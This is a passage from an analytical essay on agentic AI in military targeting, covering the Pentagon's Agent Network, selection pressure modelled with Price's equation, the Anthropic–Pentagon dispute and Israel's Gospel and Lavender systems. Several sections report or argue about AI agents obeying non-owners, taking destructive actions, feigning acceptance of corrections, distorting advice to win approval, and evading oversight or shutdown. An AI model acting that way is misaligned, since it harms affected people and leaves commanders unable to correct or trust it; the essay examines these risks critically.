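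Such a chain can have a very direct impact with hardly any agency. Once the soldier approves the launcher on the forest road as a target, the software could follow a fixed script that sends the coordinates, alerts the battery and loads the firing data. The software would make no choices, and a conventional program could do the same job. US commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. A scripted chain is hard to put in either category, because it carries out most of the steps without making any of the decisions.

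The table compares the four cases. The entries for Agent Network are partly inferred because the Department has published little about how it works.

| | Image classifier | Language model ranking a list | Agent Network | One-approval chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Closed: fixed classes | Fairly open if "importance" is undefined | Open, within the commander's guidance | Closed: strike the approved target |
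| Steps without a prompt | One per image | One or a few | Probably many | Several, in a fixed order |
| Initiative | Runs on each new image | None | Scans without a query; may choose what to look into | None before approval |
| Tools | None | None needed | Intelligence and operational systems | Data links and fire-control computers |
| Memory and plans | None | The current conversation | Undisclosed; Lumbra's Nebula has both | None needed |
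| Human decisions before an attack | All the usual ones | All the usual ones | The commander's choice, and whatever checks follow | One, or two with a pilot |

The systems in the last two columns could be joined. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile once developers connect it to new tools. If Agent Network's proposals fed an automated chain, an open-ended search would lead to a scripted attack with one approval in between. There is no public report of anyone doing this, but Palantir makes software for both systems.

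The Pentagon wants agents that act on their own in computer networks. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes the Army's Project Griffin, in which agents would take in data from network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions. Documents that Biddle obtained for *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) show that the military is also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. So the assurance about Agent Network doesn't extend to military agents in general.

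### Does scanning without a query amount to initiative?

Continuous scanning is weak evidence by itself that Agent Network is an agent. A smoke alarm also scans continuously. An image classifier can run on every new satellite picture, and a saved search can send an email whenever a new document matches it, because a person made the request once, in advance. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* gives "running a scheduled search" as an example of what an agent does, but that standard would make many ordinary programs agents.

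A better test is whether the system chooses its own searches or runs only those an engineer could have listed in advance. Suppose the staff has told Agent Network to report any sign of mobile launchers. In one version, the software compares each new image and intercepted message with a stored description and raises an alert when something matches. In another, an agent detects that fuel deliveries to a civilian depot have doubled, although nobody had asked about fuel or that depot. It looks up who owns the depot, requests older images of the yard, finds wheel tracks of the right width and proposes the depot as a target.

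The second version shows initiative in how it pursues an objective, though the commander still sets the objective. Someone reviewing the result of a fixed search can ask whether the description of a launcher was good, but someone reviewing the agent's result has to follow a line of investigation that may be different every time and ask what the agent would have found if it had looked elsewhere.

The Department's wording fits either version. "Continuously scan" suggests the fixed search, while the term "agents" and Lumbra's multi-step action chains suggest the investigation. Agent Network probably has some initiative of the second kind, but no public source shows how much.

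An agent that chooses its own questions also depends more on understanding what the commander wants. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) calls this a major scientific hurdle for COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool that the Army tried in California in July. COA-GPT is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. To reduce misunderstandings, officers can direct its agents by drawing on a shared map as well as by typing.

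### Whether the agents are reliable enough

One objection is that language models cannot do such work dependably. Defense One's article on the launch cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who made a mathematical version of the argument in July 2025. A transformer, the design behind most language models, performs a limited number of operations for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces. Under the time-hierarchy theorem, some problems need more steps than any given limit allows. A model can't reliably solve a problem that needs more steps than it can perform, and may produce a wrong answer that sounds confident.

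The limit applies to a single short answer, but it is much weaker for an agent, which can write out thousands of intermediate steps and pass calculations to an ordinary program. If the task were to match 300 aircraft to 200 targets, the agent could call an optimiser, as a staff officer would. The theorem also doesn't show which military tasks, if any, lie beyond a model with tools. Experience since then has gone against the pessimistic reading, as agents in late 2026 often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon.

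However, success at long programming tasks is only partial evidence about targeting. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. No comparable test shows whether a depot still has a civilian use, and a wrong answer may look as well supported as a right one. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military, which started to plan a response. According to sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the report was false and someone had used AI to produce it.

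Old data can cause similar trouble even when the model works correctly. The school in Minab was part of the Iranian base next door until someone fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One's account of the preliminary investigation. An agent that relied on the agency's database would have repeated the mistake within seconds, but one that compared the entry with recent images might have caught it. Continuous scanning could therefore make targeting more accurate if the agents also spend time looking for evidence against their own proposals. The Department advertises how quickly its agents present options, but doesn't say how long anyone takes to check them. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human authentication (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster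 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Agents can also misbehave in ways that a simpler tool cannot. In March 2026, researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere found that agents built on Claude or the Chinese model Kimi had obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and taken destructive actions on computer systems. A Cornell paper from the same month warned of an "illusion of control", in which an agent appears to accept a correction that has no lasting effect. A commander might tell the agents to stop proposing fuel stores, get an acknowledgement and not notice that fuel stores still influenced the ranking.

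Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* cites both papers while introducing WarClaw, a military agent from Edgerunner AI. The company's founder, Tyler Saltsman, who has a rival product to sell, uses such findings to argue against agents built on the best-known models, but he did not write either paper. Both papers are evidence that these failures can happen, but weaker evidence of how often they would happen in Agent Network, which may use newer models and tighter permissions.

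### Keeping track of many agents

Even if each agent were fairly reliable, somebody would still have to know what all of them were doing. A Pentagon intelligence security official, who does not work directly on Agent Network, told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that people could build their own. The official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

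Many people could build agents. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* says that GenAI.mil offers staff commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the platform reached 1.5 million users in about six months. Most of them presumably use it to write and summarise, so the figure doesn't show how many agents there are. An Army official involved in the search for cybersecurity agents warned that having "a bunch of agents roaming around" would leave the Army more exposed if adversaries could attack them.

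Buyers often can't rely on developers to have checked that their agents are safe. Only 19.4 per cent of the systems in *The AI Agent Index* disclosed a formal safety policy in early 2025, and fewer than 10 per cent reported an external safety evaluation. The Department promises that Agent Network will undergo rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight, which is more than a homemade agent is likely to get. A common network could also make supervision easier, since one office could set permissions and keep logs for everyone.

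Mistakes can also spread between agents that share a network. Suppose one agent misreads a shipping record and reports that the depot stores missile parts. A second repeats the claim in a summary, and a third finds both the report and the summary and tells the commander that two sources support the strike. An analyst who checked only the second or third agent's work might find nothing wrong, because each accurately reported what it had found. To catch the error, the analyst would have to trace both sources back to the same shipping record and read it.

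## Selection pressure: why demand for targets might favour agents

Hegseth ordered officials to develop agents for battle management, which is enough to explain why Agent Network exists. The further claim is that demand for more targets, faster, would lead a military to favour agents even if nobody had set out to buy them. That would be a selection pressure, a persistent tendency for people to buy, keep, copy or further train systems with a certain trait more often than systems without it.

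### What selection requires

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies to AI the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. Individuals must vary, later ones must tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Targeting software meets all three because products differ, developers build each version on the last, and some products reach more military units than others. But these conditions show only that selection will happen, not which traits it will favour, since they would also hold if buyers always chose the cheapest tool.

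An equation that George Price published in 1970 measures how much selection changes a particular trait. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form that suits market shares:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- **z** is the trait, here a system's agency score.
- **z̄** is the average score, with each system weighted by its share of use, and **Δz̄** is the change in that average from one period to the next.
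- **w** is a system's fitness, meaning its share afterwards divided by its share before. A system whose share grows by half has a w of 1.5.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and agency. It is positive if the more agentic systems tend to gain share and negative if they tend to lose it.
- **Δz** is the difference in agency between a system and its own successor.
- **E(w Δz)** is the average of those differences, weighted by the shares afterwards.

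Gardner calls the covariance "selection" and the last term "transmission". Suppose three systems supply all of a force's nominations, and someone scores each one's agency from 0 to 5.

| System | Agency (z) | Share before | Share after | Fitness (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 1 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Ranking tool | 2 | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Search agent | 4 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |

Average agency rises by 0.3, from 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2. *The Price Equation Program* notes that the covariance accounts for the whole change if the systems themselves stay the same. The covariance is the average of w times z (2.2) minus the average of w (always 1) times the average of z (1.9), which is also 0.3.

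If officials accept the search agent's next version only with fewer permissions, which cuts its score from 4 to 3, the transmission term is 0.3 × −1 = −0.3 and the average stays at 1.9. Users still favoured the agent, but the restrictions cancelled the effect. In a different case, all three systems keep their original shares, but their suppliers rebuild them on a commercial model that adds a point of agency to each. The covariance is zero, but average agency rises by one point even though nobody in the force preferred agents.

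The equation is an identity, as Gardner stresses, and doesn't predict anything; it only divides a change into its parts once the shares are known. We also can't extend the example by assuming another 0.3 each year. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the equation in its most abstract form lacks the information needed to follow selection through several rounds. In the example, applying the same three fitness values again would give shares that add up to 107 per cent.

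A positive covariance also doesn't show that agency caused a system's success. The search agent might have gained share because it came with a platform staff already had open all day. Hendrycks, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, therefore adds the stricter condition that the trait must itself cause part of the difference in how far systems spread.

### Who does the selecting

Purchasing is the best documented place where selection could act. The larger Maven contract and Hegseth's plan to base future funding on use and mission results both reward tools that supply targets. But the Maven contract grew before Agent Network existed, so the increase can't have been a reward for that project. Hegseth does ask for agents by name in his strategy, but that doesn't show that the military chose them over simpler tools because they produced better or faster nominations.

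Commanders and their staffs also select among tools when they decide which ones to use. The clearest public example comes from Probasco's study of the XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators selected for accuracy by switching off some of the less accurate algorithms. General Kurilla routinely judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, but that standard would favour an agent only if the agent improved efficiency more than a good classifier did. A test would give similar staffs both a fast classifier and an agent, then check which tool each staff was still using six months later.

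Selection could also act through further training. The corps's analysts helped improve Maven's detection model by accepting or rejecting what it marked. A developer could similarly train a model to nominate targets by rewarding it whenever a reviewer accepted its proposal. The Department hasn't disclosed whether anyone trains Agent Network's models this way.

Training on acceptance would be risky because a reviewer's decision depends on more than the merits of the target. A tired reviewer may accept a tidy folder with two sources and reject a better target whose evidence is harder to follow. Drexler (2019) makes the more general point in *Reframing Superintelligence* that if developers optimise an adviser for the results of its advice, they also optimise it to get the advice accepted, and it may come to distort its estimates of costs and risks.

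Drexler's remedy is to have the system optimise for the result, assuming the client accepts its proposal. Suppose striking the fuel store would be worth 10 points to the commander, but reviewers accept unfamiliar targets like it only 30 per cent of the time. Striking the depot with the launcher is worth 6, and reviewers accept launchers 80 per cent of the time. A system that multiplies value by the chance of acceptance scores the fuel store at 3 and the depot at 4.8, and so ranks the depot first. It could also raise the fuel store's score by making that target look more convincing than it is. Under Drexler's rule, the fuel store scores 10 and the depot 6, and the system gains nothing by persuading reviewers.

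Drexler admits that if developers measure success by demand for a system's output, competition may still reward the most appealing advice rather than the most useful. That is a serious concern for software that nominates targets, but it applies to a simple ranking tool as well as to an agent. An agent would have an advantage only if its longer investigations produced target folders that reviewers liked better. It would also have more ways to please reviewers, since it decides where to search and what to leave out.

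### What happens when nominations outrun reviewers

The best argument that demand leads to more automation rests on arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that a staff nominates 12 targets an hour and a proper review takes 20 minutes. The number of reviewers needed is nominations per hour times minutes per review, divided by 60, so the staff needs four reviewers.

New software then raises the rate to 120 nominations an hour, which would take 40 reviewers. If there are still only four, they clear 12 an hour and the queue grows by 108. After an eight-hour shift, 864 nominations are waiting, which is 72 hours of work for all four reviewers. If the launcher under the depot roof is at the back of the queue, it will be gone long before anyone reviews its nomination.

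The staff could find 36 more reviewers, nominate fewer targets, keep four reviewers but cut each review from 20 minutes to two, or let software do most of the review. The last two options are the cheapest and quickest to adopt, so a queue creates pressure to automate.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains this kind of pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If finding a target and reviewing it take 20 minutes each, software that finds targets instantly will halve the total, and any further saving has to come from the review. In Branwen's own example, a trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay can at most double its algorithm's speed without removing the human.

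However, a staff could review only the nominations that the force has the means to strike. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran. Reviewing that many at 20 minutes each would take about 113 hours of work a day, or 15 people on eight-hour shifts. If reviewers rejected half of the nominations they opened, the headquarters would need fewer than 30 people. Reviewing the 5,000 targets a day that Manson says Maven could process would take more than 200. So even a large campaign might manage without automating the review, provided that someone or something first chose which few hundred nominations to review. If software makes that choice, people still review the nominations it selects, but the staff relies on the software's ranking because nobody examines the nominations further down.

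Cheap drones could make the problem worse by letting a force strike far more targets. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to be ready for its first operations. The officials in charge plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, although the memo's signatories say the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't come.

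The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". As far as Vincent's account shows, the memo does not mention target nomination, so the link to demand for targets is indirect. More armed drones would allow strikes on targets further down the list, and drones with cameras would also supply more images to search. If the number of strikes rose tenfold to 3,400 a day, the same 20-minute review would take about 140 people, even if they rejected nothing. The effect would be smaller if most of the drones did other jobs, such as carrying supplies or shooting down other drones.

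Automating the review of proposed targets wouldn't always favour agents. A simple program can compare a target's coordinates with the no-strike list. An agent is useful for finding out whether a depot still has a civilian use, because the answer may be in land records, recent images or a local news report. A backlog of targets awaiting review therefore creates demand for agents mainly for checks like this, where a wrong answer is hardest to notice.

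### Do tools tend to become agents?

Branwen's essay argues that the preference for agents goes well beyond queues. It responds to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed making AI safer by building it as a "tool" rather than an agent. A tool works out which action would score best and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also takes the action. Branwen's economic argument is that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver wants directions in order to arrive, and a military wants a launcher's location in order to destroy it, which may fail if the location is an hour old. Branwen writes that law, unusual situations and fear of disaster may slow the move to agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

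A system that can act may also be better at answering questions, because choosing what to look at next is itself an action. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. Similarly, an agent unsure about the shape under the depot roof could request a radar image from a better angle, while a classifier would have to judge the picture it was given. Branwen adds what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer.

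The proof assumes, as Branwen states, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Targeting provides little such data. Branwen also cites chess, where the human partners of chess programs contributed less and less until many losses came from the humans' mistakes. But every chess game ends in a result both sides can see, whereas a damage assessment may confirm a hit without showing whether the target mattered. Developers can therefore measure at once that removing the human has made decisions faster, but they can't easily tell whether it has made them better.

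Hendrycks is more pessimistic than Branwen, who argues that users will prefer agents. He argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour agents with harmful traits. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes get better results. Owners check an agent's work carefully at first, then less as months go by without a correction. An agent that is built into daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive. Hendrycks calls such behaviour "selfish", by which he means that it helps the system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything.

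People choose which systems to build and buy, so this process may be closer to breeding than to natural selection. Hendrycks argues that competition limits those choices. A general who would prefer a slower, more transparent tool may feel unable to use one if an enemy has something faster. Hegseth's strategy similarly warns against moving too slowly.

The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that selection exists to the claim that it favours agents. Hendrycks writes that once the basic conditions hold, the remaining question is how strong the pressure is. But the covariance in Price's equation can also be negative, so selection could work against agency. The operators who switched off inaccurate algorithms were selecting for reliability. Hendrycks acknowledges that accuracy, efficiency and simplicity affect which systems spread. Those traits might matter more to a targeting staff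 than agency, and a system caught hiding something from a commander might not stay in use for long. Harmful behaviour that nobody catches is a greater risk, and without published error rates it is hard to judge how much anyone would catch.

Drexler argues that useful AI need not take the form of broad, independent agents. He expects developers to supply even very advanced abilities as a collection of services, each with a limited task, a model he restated for language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. A component that spends effort on anything outside its task wastes resources, so ordinary optimisation should work against such effort. In targeting, one service might find vehicles, another check the no-strike list and a third compare munitions, with people directing the whole process.

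He also distinguishes decisions by how fast they must be made. In missile guidance or automated trading, a delay can mean losing, so people have reason to give machines control. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer senior leaders excellent options, so they would gain little by giving up the choice.

Targeting includes both strategic and tactical decisions. A list of headquarters and air defences that planners have studied for months is close to Drexler's strategic case, and he would expect people to keep control of it. The truck on the forest road is closer to his tactical case. His reasoning therefore implies pressure to automate dynamic targeting, although a fast service with a narrow task might be enough even there.

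Developers have built many agents since 2019, and the Pentagon is now among the customers, which supports Branwen on one point. These developments don't clearly refute Drexler, who never claimed that agents would be useless and treats them as one type of service. Agent Network could turn out to fit Drexler's account if its agents are narrow services under close direction, or Branwen's if they mostly direct one another.

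### Selection among suppliers: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Armed forces also choose between companies, and the most public case in 2026 was a dispute over how a supplier would let them use its model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It kept terms prohibiting "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute.

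In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

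The Department wanted the models for all lawful purposes and argued that continuing to build Claude into its systems endangered national security. Anthropic says it wanted assurances on two uses and that the government retaliated when it didn't get its way. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department relied on two separate legal powers.

The courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and could state no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The majority held that the Department had "ample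 support" for seeing a security risk of the kind that a 2018 procurement law covers.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take it up.

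Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers. Lin's order leaves it free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. The courts are deciding whether the government may impose penalties beyond the loss of a sale, such as barring defence contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work. Those penalties matter for selection because they make refusing the Pentagon more damaging to a company, and other companies can see that. CCIA, a trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk.

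This is good evidence of selection, but the trait selected for is willingness to accept the customer's terms. Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions, as the court described them, would obviously stop Claude from proposing targets for a person to approve. Maven was reportedly using Claude in the war with Iran when the removal order came, so the Department was ready to give up a capable model during a war over a disagreement about terms. The dispute could still favour autonomy indirectly, because a supplier without a ban on autonomous weapons can sell to programmes that Anthropic's terms exclude.

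A later presidential directive may extend the pressure to other companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs the heads of security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The clause also covers subcontractors and applies only as far as the law permits. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year where they need a company's products, but must report each one to the president's advisers.

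CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. That reading is plausible so soon after the dispute, but the clause doesn't mention use limits. It refers to the memorandum's general policies, one of which bars companies from being able to block, disable or materially change a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A remote off switch would plainly conflict with that policy. It is less clear whether the policy also rules out a contract term that prohibits some uses but gives the supplier no technical means to prevent them.

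### Pressure in the other direction

The same part of NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It orders research on those qualities and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the government to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). If that happens, a supplier could lose sales because its agent behaved unpredictably.

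Analysts disagree about whether the memorandum favours speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts it as one of two directives that show the administration becoming more careful. The text supports both readings. It sets the same 120-day deadline for testing methods and for faster procurement of the most advanced models, but doesn't specify which should take priority if testing is slower than procurement.

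Its definitions also show why more control doesn't always mean less agency. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. An agent can meet that standard, which in some ways suits it better than a classifier, because a classifier has no objective to redirect after training. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct them when necessary. That becomes harder as a system takes more steps and chooses its own searches, so this requirement is more likely to favour less agentic systems. A supplier might respond by limiting the agent's permissions, which in the fictional example reduced its score from 4 to 3, or by adding logs and checkpoints that leave its agency unchanged.

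Commanders have their own reasons to want predictable systems. They are responsible for the strikes they approve, and their staff can plan around a classifier that always fails in snow more easily than around an agent that fails for a different reason each time. Users can act on this preference, as the corps's operators did, but only when they can see the failure.

The strongest alternative explanation for more agentic military AI is civilian demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. A company that wants software to handle its invoices or repair its code adds to this demand without having any interest in targets. NSPM-11 directs agencies to close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff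 can use. Under that order and Hegseth's 30-day criterion for new models, the military will receive more agentic models whenever the civilian market does.

This is the case in the fictional example where every system gained a point but the shares never changed. Testing whether demand for targets adds anything would require comparing military systems with commercial ones built on the same model at the same time. If targeting units repeatedly chose the versions with more initiative and fewer checkpoints, and kept them because they supplied targets faster, that would be evidence of a separate military pressure. If the military versions were usually more restricted, the Pentagon would be slowing a trend that began elsewhere.

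## Goal generation: does proposing targets mean choosing ends?

An armed force might prefer agents and still have people set every goal. The third premise is that systems that propose targets come to set ends or criteria that no person gave them. Whether they do depends on how much of the work of proposing targets they take over. The steps below are ordered from the most closed task to the most open.

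| Step | Military example | What people have already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find instances of a given class | Mark every mobile launcher in today's satellite images | The class |
| 2. Rank them | Put forty known missile targets in order of importance | The list, and the meaning of "importance" if anyone defined it |
| 3. Propose a new class of target | Suggest fuel stores to a staff that had listed only launchers | The objective, which is to stop missile attacks |
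| 4. Break a commander's intent into sub-objectives | Turn "keep the port open" into blinding the enemy's radars, cutting off fuel and delaying repairs | The intent |
| 5. Choose which ends to pursue | Give up the port and put pressure on the enemy's government instead | At most a very general mission |

Software chooses ends in the full sense only at the fifth step, which Blanchard and Bruun considered mostly an aspiration.

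Software can, however, start to set criteria at the third step. If it suggests fuel stores, the staff reads the argument and the commander adds them to the list of priorities, then a person has adopted the criterion and the software has only given advice. But if the software nominates fuel stores by itself, and they reach the staff mixed in with the launchers, it has set a criterion that nobody gave it. This can happen even at the second step, if software such as Maven ranks targets by an undefined "importance".

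The fourth step produces goals in the everyday sense. They are meant to serve somebody else's intent, but they can still go against it. "Delaying repairs" might mean cratering a road or killing the civilian engineers who mend it, and the commander may never have considered the second option and would have refused it.

So goal generation begins wherever the software supplies a standard that no person has chosen or reviewed. That is usually the third step.

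### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza is the most closely reported case of software proposing targets on a large scale. Journalists have focused on two systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender rates people.

The demand for targets came before the war. According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, the Israeli air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks in earlier conflicts, and in 2019 the government announced a targeting directorate to build up a stock of targets in advance. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, later said that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. Those figures appear in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 report on the Gospel by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine.

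A December 2024 Washington Post investigation describes the Gospel as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. An analyst vetted the software's recommendations, and a senior officer added the targets that passed to the target bank. The fabric search belongs on the first step because people had decided that buried rockets were targets and that the fabric was a sign of them.

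*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) made the Lavender system public, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, explain the method in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Analysts supply data on a fairly small number of people they have confirmed as militants. The algorithm compares these people with everybody else, using phone locations, messages, payments, family ties and other data, to find what sets them apart. It then scores the rest of the population by similarity to them. Officers choose a cut-off score, and the people above it become potential targets.

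Computer scientists call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the training data contain confirmed militants but no confirmed civilians. The unlabelled group is everyone whose status is unknown. Errors are hard to measure because a high score for someone in that group could be a mistake or a correctly identified militant, and only a separate investigation can show which.

The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the army changed its policy after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It had previously marked only senior commanders for killing in their homes, but it extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. It had no ready list of the junior members, so Lavender supplied the names, as many as 37,000 at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the software had correctly identified the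 affiliation of 90 per cent. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use.

A senior officer whom the article calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. He described constant pressure from above: "Bring us more targets." On days with too few targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then proposed police officers and civil defence workers as targets.

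### The military's denials, and what other evidence supports

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this. *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian* states that the IDF does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It says that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. It also rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the same text with an opening line that calls some of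 the newspaper's claims "baseless in fact".

The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. The Lieber Institute's *Inside IDF Targeting*, an outside account of the formal procedure, supports part of this claim. It reports that lawyers from the IDF's International Law Department review each target that planners propose, and that Israel's positions on targeting law are well within the mainstream. This is stronger evidence about the rules and the staff who apply them than about what intelligence units did in October 2023.

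Nobody disputes that the Gospel exists or that it is meant to speed up targeting. The IDF said in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The evidence for Lavender's scores is also good. Three people familiar with the systems described the scores to The Washington Post. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that any such system exists.

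However, the IDF's word "database" has some independent support. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), New York Times journalists interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Sixteen of them described databases, including one code-named Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. Soldiers may have used "Lavender" both for the list and for the model that scored people on it.

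Three news organisations have separately reported that targets received little review. The Washington Post's sources said that at the start of the war the army cut the human-derived intelligence needed to validate a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, and at certain times the only check was that the target was male. Three officers told the Times that some units treated a listing in Lavender as confirmation. Officers elsewhere would confirm someone only after overhearing the person talk about a role in Hamas's military wing. The IDF answered that relying on Lavender alone was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. Practice evidently varied a great deal, so B.'s 20 seconds can't be taken as typical of the whole army.

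Some of the most striking claims are less well supported. The figures of 37,000 names and 90 per cent accuracy come only from +972 Magazine's sources, and the lower threshold on slow days comes from one officer. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used the tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems, though it finds that the evidence suggests a concern with speed more than accuracy. *Naza*, a documentary that won a prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, adds testimony from soldiers, but it is not an independent check on the reporting of Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender article and made the film with Rachel Szor.

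### What a lower cut-off does

B.'s remark about the threshold matters even if he is its only source, because almost any score of this kind would have the same effect. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters and 98,000 are civilians. A model scores everyone, and the staff nominates whoever reaches the cut-off.

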